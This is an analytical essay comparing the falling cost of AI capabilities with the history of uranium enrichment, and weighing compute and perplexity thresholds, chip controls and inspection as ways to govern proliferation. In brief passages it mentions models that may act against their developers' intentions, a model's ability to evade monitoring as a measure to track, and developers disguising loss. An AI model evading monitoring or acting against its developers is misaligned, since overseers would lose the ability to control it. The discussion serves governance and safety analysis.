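Ho and colleagues (2024) produced the best-known estimate for language models by analysing hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They concluded that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient, with the computation needed for a given performance halving roughly every eight months. Because their method was statistical, it could not show which inventions had produced the gain.

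Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find those inventions by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed or replaced components of a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to predict text equally well. Most changes cut the computation needed by less than half. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for innovations the team had not tested, it could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

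Most of the missing gain appeared when the training runs were made larger. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target, but 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better balance between model size and training data, which developers adopted in 2022, multiplied the gain by another 3.7 at that scale. Smaller improvements brought the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

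That is still lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, while leading models in 2023 had thousands of times more. A small error in the estimate of how quickly the LSTM improves with size would change the result considerably. But the gain already grows with scale within the experiments, so that finding does not depend on the extrapolation.

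More recent work suggests that data contributed more than these experiments could show. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, very little by current standards, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

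The table applies these rates to the hypothetical $100 million capability. It assumes that hardware also becomes 1.4 times cheaper each year, which is close to the doubling every two years that Pilz and colleagues report.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly gain in efficiency | With cheaper hardware | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold | 3.9-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
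| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 2.9-fold | 2.1 years | 4.3 years |
| Patel and Han, small scale, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 2.6-fold | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale, 2012–2023 | 1.5-fold | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years | 6.2 years |
| Cost halves every year (illustration) | – | 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

The waits differ only by a factor of about two. The gap between 22,000-fold and 100-fold looks much larger because those totals compound over more than a decade. All the measured rates leave out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer rewards good results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, brought as much improvement as a tenfold increase in training computation. The waits for capabilities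 that depend on reasoning may therefore have been shorter than the measured rates imply.

### Who benefits when gains depend on scale

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A new technique might save only 10% of the compute in a 10²⁰ FLOP training run but make a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times more efficient. A large company would then gain far more from it than a university laboratory, even if both could read the same paper.

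Many estimates ignore this and treat progress in algorithms as a multiplier that applies equally to every training budget. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes that assumption in its main estimate but acknowledges that the saving might vary with the level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says the assumption is mistaken and describes an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms add nothing unless the developer also has enough computation to use them.

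New methods that save more at larger scales can still make an expensive capability cheaper. They save the most when reaching the capability with old methods would take a huge training run. Once the capability needs only a modest run, the next such method saves less. The cost of a fixed capability would then fall quickly at first and more slowly later, so assuming a constant yearly rate of decline probably understates how long the $1 million developer has to wait.

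The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers, because the mixture of experts halves the computation needed at every size. The developers in this example invent nothing new and only buy more computation. Some of the progress that researchers attributed to better algorithms may therefore have come from higher spending.

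### DeepSeek-V3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and reported that the final training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. V3 matched or beat the original GPT-4 on many standard tests.

V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula above gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as much computation. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic in a less precise number format, which its chips could process faster.

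The $5.6 million covers only V3's final training. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of training a separate reasoning model, R1, whose answers DeepSeek used to improve V3. The company had to own or rent a large group of chips long before that final training began. Like the market price of enrichment, the figure is roughly what the work costs a producer that already has the equipment and expertise.

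Another company training a similar model in 2025 would have needed less research than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek published its methods along with the model. The company would still have needed engineers who could keep thousands of chips working together. DeepSeek's result is good evidence that the computation for a model of GPT-4's standard had become much cheaper, but a new company could not have built one from scratch for $5.6 million.

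### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI published an unusually long record of its own progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better and perfect prediction would score zero.

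METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures within two days. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits one straight line to the models released before February 2026 and another to those released afterwards. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year on the first line and 0.156 a year on the second, about seven times as fast.

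That ratio is large in large part because progress was slow in the earlier period. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The first line falls by less than that over the following three years. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

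One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. The LessWrong contributor gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, ordinary human research could explain the jump, and progress need not continue at the same rate. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of the measurement, since newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. But in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared published models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice of text made little difference to his results.

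The acceleration is therefore probably real, but its cause is uncertain. The loss of OpenAI's models fell because of better methods, better data and larger budgets together, and the figures do not separate these effects. They show how quickly the best model improved, not how quickly the cost of a fixed capability fell. Estimating how quickly others can copy an older model would also require knowing how much computation each model took.

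### Why loss is not the same as dangerous capability

Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, points out that reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems without changing their loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

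The difference extended beyond one model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. The report covered a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss had mostly been flat.

Ivanov estimated how much capability grows at a fixed loss, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose developers had also published the pretrained versions. With loss held fixed, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best published models were improving overall. He is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models, which may use different methods.

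Loss is also an average over a large amount of text, most of it unrelated to anything dangerous, so a model might get much better at finding software vulnerabilities while its loss hardly changed. Some abilities appear abruptly as loss falls, and nobody can reliably predict the loss at which a particular one will appear. Specialised models can be dangerous even if they take little computation to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

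A developer could even make the loss misleading on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z, and so predicts ordinary text terribly because it gives no probability to many common words. This matters because Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits based partly on loss. He acknowledges that loss is hard to compare between companies, ignores progress outside pretraining and has no direct connection to tests of what a model can do. Those tests are better evidence of how dangerous a model is.

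### Getting a capability without training it

Once someone has paid to train a large model, a developer can cheaply copy much of its ability through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the larger one's answers. These answers are more informative than ordinary text because they show how to solve the problems the developer cares about. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released several small models trained this way, some of which could run on a single consumer graphics card.

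Publishing a model's parameters, also called its weights, spares everyone else the cost of training it. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model, retrain it for a new purpose or remove its safeguards. The company can't withdraw the weights once they are published, whereas if it only sold access over the internet, it could refuse a customer or block a dangerous request. Theft of unpublished weights can have the same effect.

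The best open-weight models match the best closed ones after a much shorter delay than the waits in the table. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this delay as "often less than a year", based on studies from 2024 and 2025. The best open-weight models were still some months behind at the end of 2026.

Open-weight models may be slowly falling further behind the best models. Ivanov finds that the best open-weight reasoning models gained 13.3 points a year on Epoch AI's index, while the best models of any kind gained 16.6. If both trends continue, the lag will grow by about two and a half months each year. Comparing released models also understates the leaders' advantage, because OpenAI's record includes an internal model with a lower loss than its newest public one.

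Users of an open-weight model still have to pay to run it, and the largest models need several expensive chips. The cost of running a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) cites estimates that the price of using a model of a given quality fell at least ninefold a year. It calculates that running a model ten times larger for the same money benefits a user as much as about 100 times more training computation would. These gains stop once the user can afford the best model available.

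Users can also use more computation for each answer. A reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens of intermediate work, and a user can ask for many attempts at a problem and keep the best. This extra computation can substitute for some training computation, which makes legal thresholds that count only training computation less effective. Someone who needs a single answer may not mind paying a hundred times the usual price for it. However, longer computation eventually helps less, and extra attempts help most when the user can check which answer is right.

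### Will small developers catch up?

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that "meek" models, those trained on a small fixed budget, will eventually perform almost as well as the best. They start from the scaling law, an observed relationship between loss and computation:

L = A · C^(−α) + L₀

L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The paper sets α at 0.155, so doubling the computation reduces the rest of the loss by only about 10%. It assumes that everyone's effective computation grows by a factor of 2.8 each year from better algorithms and by another factor of 1.4 from cheaper hardware. The leader also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, while the meek developer's spending stays the same.

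The table follows two developers that start with the same budget and the same model. It sets the removable part of their loss at 1.00 in the first year.

| Years | Meek developer's removable loss | Leader's removable loss | Gap | Leader's spending relative to the meek developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 67 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.10 | About 340,000 |

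The gap is widest after about 3.3 years. By the tenth year, the leader has almost nothing left to improve, so the gap has more than halved even though the leader is spending hundreds of thousands of times as much. With a less favourable scaling law, the gap would peak after about ten years. Jayson Lynch told MIT Sloan, "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long."

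The evidence from the market was mixed. In 2025 the researchers compared the best models in a fixed price range with the best at any price, and found that the gap on a test of general knowledge had shrunk considerably. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough guide to training cost, the gap seemed constant or growing. They were also unsure whether the argument applies to reinforcement learning, since a model that learns from practice is not limited to imitating human text.

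A year later, the same group, Fogelson and colleagues, proved that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. The gap usually persists or grows on a measure with no upper limit.

They use long tasks as an example. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps and another in 0.01%. On a test of single steps, the models score 99.9% and 99.99%. But if any mistake makes the whole task fail, the first model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 690 steps, and the second has an even chance of finishing one of about 6,900. A user who needs short answers would hardly notice the difference, but one who wants a model to run a long project would pay a lot for the lower error rate.

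The opposing view is that efficiency encourages leading AI developers to spend more, because a larger budget can become more attractive when each dollar of computation produces a better model. OpenAI reportedly spent about twenty times as much on GPT-4 as on GPT-3, although falling costs would have let it remake GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies similar reasoning to research, using a model in which progress depends on both researchers and the computers that test their ideas. If AI makes the researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has reason to buy more computing power. A leading company could then use its better models to speed up research and keep the resulting algorithms secret.

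Neither example proves that efficiency caused the extra spending, since companies were also responding to customers and competitors. Spending also can't grow 3.57-fold a year indefinitely. But the scale experiments support the view that large companies gain more from new algorithms, and secrecy could slow the smaller ones further. Fogelson and colleagues accept both points but reply that these effects only delay convergence, as long as some progress still reaches everyone. Their argument is about the long run and is little help in predicting the next few years.

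When a capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level of performance, it can spread even while the leading developers stay ahead. A model that can guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon is still dangerous if a better model exists elsewhere. Fogelson and colleagues expect small developers to reach capabilities of this kind eventually. They make an exception for dangers that keep growing with performance, such as attacks that hit more targets or adapt faster to defenders as models improve. In those cases, a lasting lead could be valuable, and the leader could use it for defence.

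A leading developer has some time to study a dangerous capability before others have it, a period that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson call a "governance window". At the measured rates, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would probably need about two or three years to catch up if it had to train its own model. Open weights have recently cut that to less than a year, so the length of the window depends heavily on what leading developers publish and how well they protect the rest.

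## Where the nuclear and AI cases agree and differ

If smaller developers can reproduce a dangerous AI capability within a few years, rules for the leading companies alone will protect people for only a limited time. The history of enrichment suggests the same conclusion through a short argument:

1. Some capabilities remain dangerous after the leaders have moved beyond them.
2. The cost of reaching such a capability falls.
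3. More actors can therefore reach it.
4. Limits on the leaders alone therefore do not contain the danger.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz reach much the same conclusion about AI without mentioning uranium. They expect dangerous capabilities to spread even if leading developers restrict access to their models. The parallel between cheaper enrichment and cheaper training is inferred from the two histories, so each step of the comparison needs checking against both.

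### How well the steps hold

Nothing the nuclear powers built after 1945 made cities safer from a Hiroshima-type bomb, so the danger from uranium stayed fixed. The most disputed part of the argument is whether the danger from any AI capability also stays fixed.

Costs fell in both cases, but less steadily for uranium. Most of the saving in enrichment came from a single switch, from diffusion to centrifuges, and lasers have not yet produced a similar saving. AI training has become cheaper through many separate improvements in chips, data and algorithms, so slow progress in one of them is less likely to stop the trend.

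Lower costs let more countries enrich uranium, but Iraq and Libya found that they needed organisation as well as money. Organisation matters in AI too, but much less of it is needed to use a published model, because anyone who downloads one gets a finished product rather than the crates of parts that Libya received.

Most countries that could have made nuclear weapons chose not to, because of alliances, the NPT or a lack of motive. These restraints work on governments, which have allies and trade to lose. A criminal group or a lone user of a published model has less to lose, so restraint among states is weak evidence that AI users will hold back.

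The number of capable actors also matters. If each of n actors has an independent chance q of misusing a capability, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each of 20 states has a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 10,000 users and a 0.01% chance for each, it is 63%, although each user is 500 times less likely than each state to cause harm. These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the influence that real actors have on one another. But it shows why a capability that reaches thousands of people can be dangerous even if nearly all of them behave well.

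The nuclear record also supports the claim that limiting only the leaders is not enough. Treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union capped the largest arsenals but did not hinder Pakistan's weapons programme. By contrast, the NPT requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but exempts the five nuclear-armed states it recognises. AI rules based on training computation resemble the arms treaties because they cover the developers with the largest training runs and exempt those below a threshold.

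The leaders in a technology still deserve particular attention because others often get it from them. A. Q. Khan took his designs from Urenco, and open-weight models come from companies that could afford to train them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Such limits can delay the danger and give governments time to prepare, so this conclusion is better than the fourth step of the argument, which makes them sound useless.

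### Who draws the comparison, and who rejects it

OpenAI's leaders have compared the two technologies for years. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need an agency like the IAEA to inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing resources. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take more from nuclear policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They propose a form of deterrence between states and efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, including tracking advanced chips much as governments track fissile material.

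Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a model for AI policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that building them keeps getting cheaper, so stopping the spread would take unprecedented international coordination. They also think that restricting AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same systems. They would rather make society better able to withstand misuse.

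Critics of non-proliferation accept two steps of the nuclear argument, that costs fall and that more actors gain access. They disagree with its advocates about how much danger this creates and whether governments can do anything useful to slow it.

### Whether AI has a fixed danger threshold

There is a good case that nothing in AI corresponds to 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, because the harm a model can do often depends on what defenders have. If a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, but defenders use a better model to find and repair those flaws first, the older model loses most of its value to an attacker. Progress by the leading developers would then reduce the danger from everyone behind them, which never happened with nuclear weapons.

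The harm an AI model can do also depends on the user's skill, tools and materials. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a model often can't tell whether a request is part of an attack, because the same email or piece of code may be harmless in another setting. Uranium in a given arrangement cannot sustain a chain reaction below a critical mass, but no comparable physical law determines when a model becomes dangerous.

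Heim and Pilz agree that advanced models could help defenders find software flaws, but warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when defenders have the better model. A model could design a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to millions of people. If an older model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, it could still do so after defenders had a better one.

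A company can also define a danger by its consequences. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. That standard stays the same when a more capable model appears. AI has no sharp physical boundary at which it becomes dangerous, but this does not set it apart from uranium, which also becomes more useful for weapons by degrees. Experts still dispute the 20% enrichment line.

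This answer works for particular capabilities but not for AI in general. Biological weapons are the most plausible example of a fixed threshold, while many kinds of cyberattack probably have a moving one. Even in biology, the threshold is fixed only in the sense that progress by the leaders does not automatically raise it. Other measures could still raise it. For example, if companies that make synthetic DNA screened their orders better, a novice with the same model could do less.

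### Limits in kilograms and limits in computation

Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes 5,050 SWU, as it did in 1945, so a limit in SWU or kilograms does not weaken over time. A limit in FLOP does weaken as algorithms improve, because the same capability then takes less computation.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP when a rule comes into force, and algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor g each year. After t years, the capability takes:

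C(t) = 10²⁶ / gᵗ

The table uses Patel and Han's rate of 1.9-fold a year and the 2.8-fold rate from Ho and colleagues.

| Years after the rule | SWU for 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium | FLOP for the capability at 1.9-fold a year | FLOP for the capability at 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,050 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 5,050 | 5.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 5,050 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
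| 3 | 5,050 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 5,050 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10²³ |

California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In the example, the compute needed to train a model with the capability drops below the Californian threshold almost at once and below the European one after 2.2 to 3.6 years. To keep covering the capability, a legislature would have to halve its threshold every 8 to 13 months. The decline might later slow, since many algorithmic improvements save less in smaller training runs.

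Under the European law, the Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can designate a model that falls below it. California law requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. These provisions help only if officials know what developers are doing, and companies usually keep secret how much computation they use in training.

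On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. He also said that because the rules relied on the 10²⁶ threshold alone, they did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

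The disclosure shows that a capable model can fall below the Californian threshold. It does not show how quickly the threshold is becoming outdated, because Anthropic did not say how much computation the same capability used to take. Anthropic also said only "most", so its strongest models may have used more, as a commenter notes in the discussion under backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. The commenter guesses that recent improvements have cut the computation needed by about two-thirds, so a model that once took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would still take 10²⁶.

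Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would impose costs on smaller developers and help better-funded competitors. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the threshold was about 100 times below the 10²⁷ FLOP associated with leading models. According to McCandlish's disclosure four days later, some leading models were less than ten times above the threshold.

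Restricting the rule to large developers would partly answer Sacks, but it would leave out the small developers who gain most from the access effect. If the rule includes them, cheaper hardware will let more developers cross any fixed threshold each year, and many of their models will by then be ordinary. A compute threshold can therefore burden the developer of a harmless model that was trained inefficiently and miss a dangerous model that needed less compute.

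Nuclear negotiators face a similar difficulty when they limit machines. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped the number of centrifuges and also restricted newer models, because each can do more separative work. Its 300 kg limit on enriched uranium did not need to account for the type of centrifuge.

### Limits based on what a model can do

A limit on capability would avoid the weakness of compute thresholds, because it would apply however efficiently a developer trained the model. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree to limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

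Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, the exponential of the pretraining loss, as a shared measure. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of e^0.9, or about 2.5, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens. They want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they do not say where the threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

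A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on computation. Perplexity measures a result of training, so a more efficient algorithm does not weaken the limit. For this reason, a METR commentator quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase called it "directionally much better than just compute", but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He supports shared measures but thinks perplexity is a poor basis for a limit. His best evidence comes from OpenAI's own models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137, while the reasoning model o3 had a higher loss, about 0.90, but scored 149. A limit set between those losses would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) adds in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that three successive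 versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is capable. But a safety limit has to establish that the models it allows are weak enough, and a high loss is poor evidence that a model is weak.

Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its model's loss look worse than it is. He expects that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may make models more likely to act against their developers' intentions. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

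Alongside loss, he would track a capability score for the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside the companies. His objections are convincing against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki had proposed combining it with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Larsen and colleagues similarly think a limit on perplexity would be better than nothing but less useful than other ways of slowing development, and that it could form part of a larger system.

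Neither proposal measures whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold of danger. A general capability score averages many tasks, so it can't establish whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. The limits in Altman and Brockman's proposal would rise over time, even though the danger from that ability would stay the same. Both proposals also focus on the leading developers. They could slow the arrival of new dangers, but a small company that reproduced an older capability might never come near the current limit.

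A direct test is better suited to a particular danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes one in which novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack, some with help from a model and some without. The testers compare how often each group succeeds. If 5% succeeded alone and 15% with the model, the model would have tripled the success rate, but somebody would still have to decide whether that increase was intolerable.

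A poor result can also mean that the testers failed to draw out what the model can do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, argues that capability tests are not on track to fill the role that policy expects of them. The uranium threshold is also disputed, but the Natural Resources Defense Council and the IAEA differed by a factor of eight on a scale they both accepted. AI developers do not yet have an agreed scale for measuring how much a model helps a novice with a biological attack.

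Companies may need both compute-based and capability-based rules for now. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows the compute thresholds in law, while its Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. Computation is easy to estimate before training begins, so regulators can use it to choose which models to examine. Capability tests can then show whether a model is dangerous, provided the compute threshold is low enough to cover that model.

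### Speed, copying and inspection

AI policy has less time to adjust than nuclear policy had. Moving from diffusion to modern centrifuges cut the electricity needed per SWU by a factor of up to fifty, but took decades. If training costs fall by a factor of 2.9 each year, as Gundlach and colleagues' large-scale estimate implies, training a model to a given capability becomes fifty times cheaper in under four years, which is less time than some treaties take to negotiate.

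A larger difference is that an AI model costs almost nothing to copy, while a country that wants uranium for a second weapon has to do another 5,050 SWU of enrichment. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 670 gigabytes and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Pakistan needed years to produce enriched uranium using the designs Khan stole from Urenco. Someone who stole a model's weights would have a finished model and need only the chips to run it.

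AI's physical bottleneck is chips, and at the frontier it is tighter than the one for centrifuges. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips, while Kemp thinks nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 100 days, if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The chips, with cooling and other equipment, might draw 40 megawatts. Three years later, at the rates in the table, reaching the same capability would take only about 1,300 to 4,200 of those chips and 2 to 6 megawatts.

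Such a run would still be easier to notice than Kemp's cafeteria-sized enrichment plant, which would draw less than a tenth of a megawatt. But many ordinary data centres use several megawatts, so electricity use alone would not show what the chips were doing.

Some proposed international agreements depend on this bottleneck. According to backslashN, one plan would let developers publish their algorithms because governments would monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If efficient algorithms let smaller clusters do the same work, the plan would have to cover many more clusters or end sooner. Another commenter in that discussion infers that secret projects would be easier than the plan's designers assumed. Both comments are quick reactions to a disclosure by one company, Anthropic, but their reasoning does not depend on its exact figures.

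AI inspectors would also have less to count than nuclear inspectors. Uranium can't vanish inside a plant, so an inspector who finds less than the records show has reason to suspect diversion. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a similar check can't reveal that it was copied.

Inspectors could instead monitor the chips. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on AI could become about as manageable as the problems nuclear inspectors have already solved. That preparation includes developing ways to check how owners use their chips without exposing commercial or military secrets. The conclusion applies to AI development that requires thousands of specialised chips, so it is less reassuring if fewer are needed.

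Independent evaluators may get some access to AI companies sooner. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to place them inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. This could be more informative than counting chips, but it is voluntary and covers only one company. Iran has shown that even a binding agreement may fail to keep inspectors inside a site.

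### Which nuclear responses could work for AI

Secrecy may delay the spread of new training methods, as the 1960–61 agreement probably delayed the spread of centrifuges. Secrecy will be harder to maintain for AI, because DeepSeek and others publish their methods and researchers often move between companies. Secrecy about finished models is more valuable, because leaked weights can't be withdrawn. Landymore reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its weights. But secrecy also hides information that regulators need, as the uncertainty over Anthropic's training computation showed.

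Chip controls can delay irresponsible actors while training an advanced AI model still takes thousands of chips. For this reason, Heim and Pilz support limiting such actors' access to computing power in some cases. Export controls on centrifuge parts similarly delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme and made it more expensive, but did not stop it. However, chips have far more civil uses than centrifuge parts, so restricting them does more economic harm and suspicious orders are harder to recognise.

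Larsen and Dean (2026) propose instead to limit how leading companies use the chips they already have (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*). Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and independent auditors would check the figures. A cap on the computing power used for research on more capable models would then move some of it to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year the point at which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

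The estimate is uncertain, but the proposal has an advantage over a limit on single training runs. If leading companies do less research, they will find fewer efficient algorithms for others to copy, so the cost of reproducing older capabilities might fall more slowly too.

Reducing countries' motives to build nuclear weapons did the most to limit how many have them, but this response is the hardest to apply to AI. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses nothing it could sell, and an ally can offer it protection in return, whereas a company that gives up a more capable model loses its next product. OpenAI said that pausing its most capable training in September 2026 had "a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Such rules could weaken the motive to race but would do little about a person who already wants to cause harm.

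A slowdown would also have to include rival governments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so a domestic slowdown would not be enough. OpenAI has suggested an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to The Decoder. The nuclear precedent is somewhat encouraging, because the United States and the Soviet Union both supported the NPT while competing with each other.

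AI policy's greatest potential advantage over nuclear policy is in defence. Governments never found a reliable way to protect cities from nuclear weapons, so they concentrated on preventing the weapons' spread and deterring their use. In AI, the developer that first reaches a dangerous capability can help others prepare for it. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach the capabilities of today's best models and become broadly available. Brockman calls the time before then a "defenders window".

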